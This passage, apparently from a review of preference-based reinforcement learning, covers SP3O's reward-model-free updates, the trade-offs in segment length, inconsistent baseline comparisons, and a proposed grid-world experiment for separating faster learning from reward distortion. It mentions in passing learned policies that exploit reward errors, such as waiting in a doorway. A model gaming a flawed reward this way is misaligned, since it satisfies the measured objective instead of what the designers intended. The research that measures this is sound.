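The experiment's synthetic labels also differ from those in the other studies because they come from the expert's log-probabilities for the recorded actions. For a policy trained with soft actor-critic, these log-probabilities correspond to advantages. A good decision has a high advantage at the timestep when it is made, even if the reward comes later. The experiment therefore shows how hard it is to recover single-step scores from such labels, but a method could rank differently when labels come from summed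 rewards.

### SP3O: learning without a reward model

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, go further and remove the reward model. Their method, published in August 2026, also does without a critic, the network that estimates future returns. It asks for several judgments of the same pair of segments and converts the share of votes directly into a difference in score. If 44 of 50 judgments favour segment $A$, the estimated probability is 0.88, and inverting the Bradley-Terry formula gives

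$$D = \log\frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 2.$$

The policy update then makes the actions in $A$ more likely in proportion to $D$. At the start of an update, every action in the segment gets the same weight, so SP3O relies on averaging over many comparisons instead of identifying the important steps within each one.

SP3O assumes that people judge more than the rewards inside the segment. For a segment of $L$ steps, the score is

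$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1}r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\hat Q(s_L,a_L),$$

where $\hat Q$ is the person's estimate of the return from the last step onwards. Someone might therefore prefer a robot that is approaching the goal to one that is moving away, even if neither reaches it in the clip. Assmus and colleagues prove that, if the labels follow this model, comparisons of segments give the correct direction for improving the current policy.

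They also derive a trade-off in the choice of segment length. If $N$ is the total number of steps that people watch and $\nu$ is the largest error in their estimates of the future, the error in estimating a policy's value is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{(L/N)\,\ln(2/\delta)}}{1-\gamma} + \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}.$$

For the same viewing time, longer segments raise the first term because there are fewer comparisons, and lower the second because less depends on guesses about the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, going from 5 to 50 steps multiplies the first term by 3.2 and the second by 0.64. In experiments on Half-Cheetah, the best segment length rose with the total viewing time, as the formula predicts.

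Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three other methods that need no reward model, on Ant, Half-Cheetah and Swimmer. They tried segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps. With at least one of these segment lengths, SP3O beat all three methods at the longest episode length in every environment. In a test that trained the language model GPT-J to write less toxic text, SP3O did about as well as the older method P3O on short continuations and reached low toxicity sooner than P3O as continuations grew longer.

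The robot results are hard to compare with those of the redistribution methods because SP3O used far more labels. For episodes of 1,000 steps and segments of 50, it uses 900 pairs per policy update and 50 simulated judgments per pair. Over 100 updates, that is 4.5 million judgments, compared with 500 labels for PAWS. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O suits only situations where feedback is easy to obtain. Their simulated labeller also had access to the rest of each episode, which a person watching a clip would have to guess.

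### No full comparison of the redistribution methods

The studies behind Hindsight PRIOR, SPW and Hindsight Preference Learning did not compare the three complete methods with one another, and PAWS was not compared with any of them. In the closest test, Gao and colleagues put SPW's weights into Hindsight PRIOR's extra loss. SPW did better with both 100 and 200 labels, but the test left out Hindsight PRIOR's world model.

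One also cannot rank the methods through the baselines they share. The table shows success rates for two of these baselines on one MetaWorld task, sweeping an object into a hole.

| Study | Labels | Ordinary single-step scores with IQL | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Preference Learning | 500 | 31% | 22% |
| SPW | 200 | 25% | 54% |
| PAWS | 500 | 66% | 66% |

Compared with the ordinary model, Preference Transformer does worse in one study, twice as well in another and equally well in the third. The datasets, labels and settings matter at least as much as the method.

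### An experiment to separate speed from distortion

A decisive comparison could start with a small grid world in which a computer can find the best policy for any reward exactly, without training an agent. The world should contain a place where the agent can wait, some events that depend on luck, and segments that mix good and bad decisions. Each method would receive the same labels and use the same reward model where possible. The comparison would include:

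- the plain preference model and a version with equal shares
- attention shares, and the same shares shuffled within each segment
- weights from a demonstration
- averages over possible futures

After fitting each reward, the researchers would freeze it and measure two things. The first is the true return of the policy that is best under the learned reward, or the average true return if several policies tie. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes this average but doesn't use it, because finding the best policies is intractable in its much larger environments. Learning speed can't affect this measurement, so a lower return than the plain model's means that redistribution has harmfully distorted the reward. The second measurement is how much practice an ordinary learning algorithm needs to come close to that best policy.

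| True return of the best policy, relative to the plain model | Practice needed | Effect of redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Less | Faster learning without harmful distortion |
| Lower | Less | Faster learning of a worse policy |
| Higher | Same | A better reward but no faster learning |
| Lower | Same or more | Distortion without a benefit |

A further control would apply each redistribution rule to the true reward and correct the total at the end of every episode, as RUDDER does. Without discounting, this leaves the best policies unchanged, so any improvement must come from easier learning.

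The experiment should cover a wide range of label counts, for example from 50 to 10,000, because a guess about which timesteps matter may help when labels are scarce but hurt when there are many. It should also use three kinds of labeller: one that sums the true rewards, one that gives chosen steps extra weight, and people who have first learned the grid world's reward. If attention shares helped with people's labels but not with plain sums, that would be evidence that the shares match human judgment. If shuffled shares worked equally well, the benefit would have to come from regularisation.

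Researchers would then test whether the results hold on robot tasks. The best policies can't be computed exactly there, so researchers would train new policies on the frozen rewards until they stopped improving, then test them again after changing the layout. They would also report STARC or EPIC distances on data that include the new policies' behaviour, because those data would show whether the policies exploit a mistake in the reward, for example by waiting in the doorway. They would use fixed datasets only if constant rewards failed on them.

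Such a study would need more than the five runs per method that most of these studies used. Success rates in Gao and colleagues' experiments often had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs. With that much variation, a study needs about 35 independent runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points.
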